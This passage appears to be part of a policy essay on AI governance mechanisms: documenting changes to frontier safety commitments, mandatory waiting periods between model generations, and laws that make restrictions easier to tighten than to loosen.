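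Reviews are more useful if the reviewers publish what they changed and why. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially altered. One goal was to become better at finding ways past its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to do so. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027, completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and took it off the list 13 days later. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted a commitment or weakened it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating those frameworks. The fines may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to violate.

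A waiting period can slow AI development without setting a threshold for dangerous capability. Amodei has proposed a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 120 days. If all work on the next one had to stop during the wait, a 90-day wait would cut the company's pace by 43 per cent and a 14-day wait would cut it by about 10 per cent. The actual effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. The law would still need a definition of "significantly more powerful", and a developer might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

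A legislature can make a line easier to tighten than to loosen. For instance, it might let an agency add a capability to the prohibited list at once but require a vote in parliament to remove one. This follows the usual argument for bans, that a mistaken restriction is easier to undo than a catastrophe. But early mistakes may become permanent. The United States kept cannabis in Schedule I, its most restrictive category of drugs, for more than half a century. Officials may also hesitate to list a capability if they know they can't undo the listing, which would defeat the purpose.

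It also isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. When the US government rewrote its chip controls in 2023, it dropped one test and added another, so some chips became easier to export in principle and many more became harder. The EU's 2026 amendment both banned nudification apps and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A law that treats tightening and loosening differently therefore has to name someone to decide which is which, and it should require separate votes on the two.
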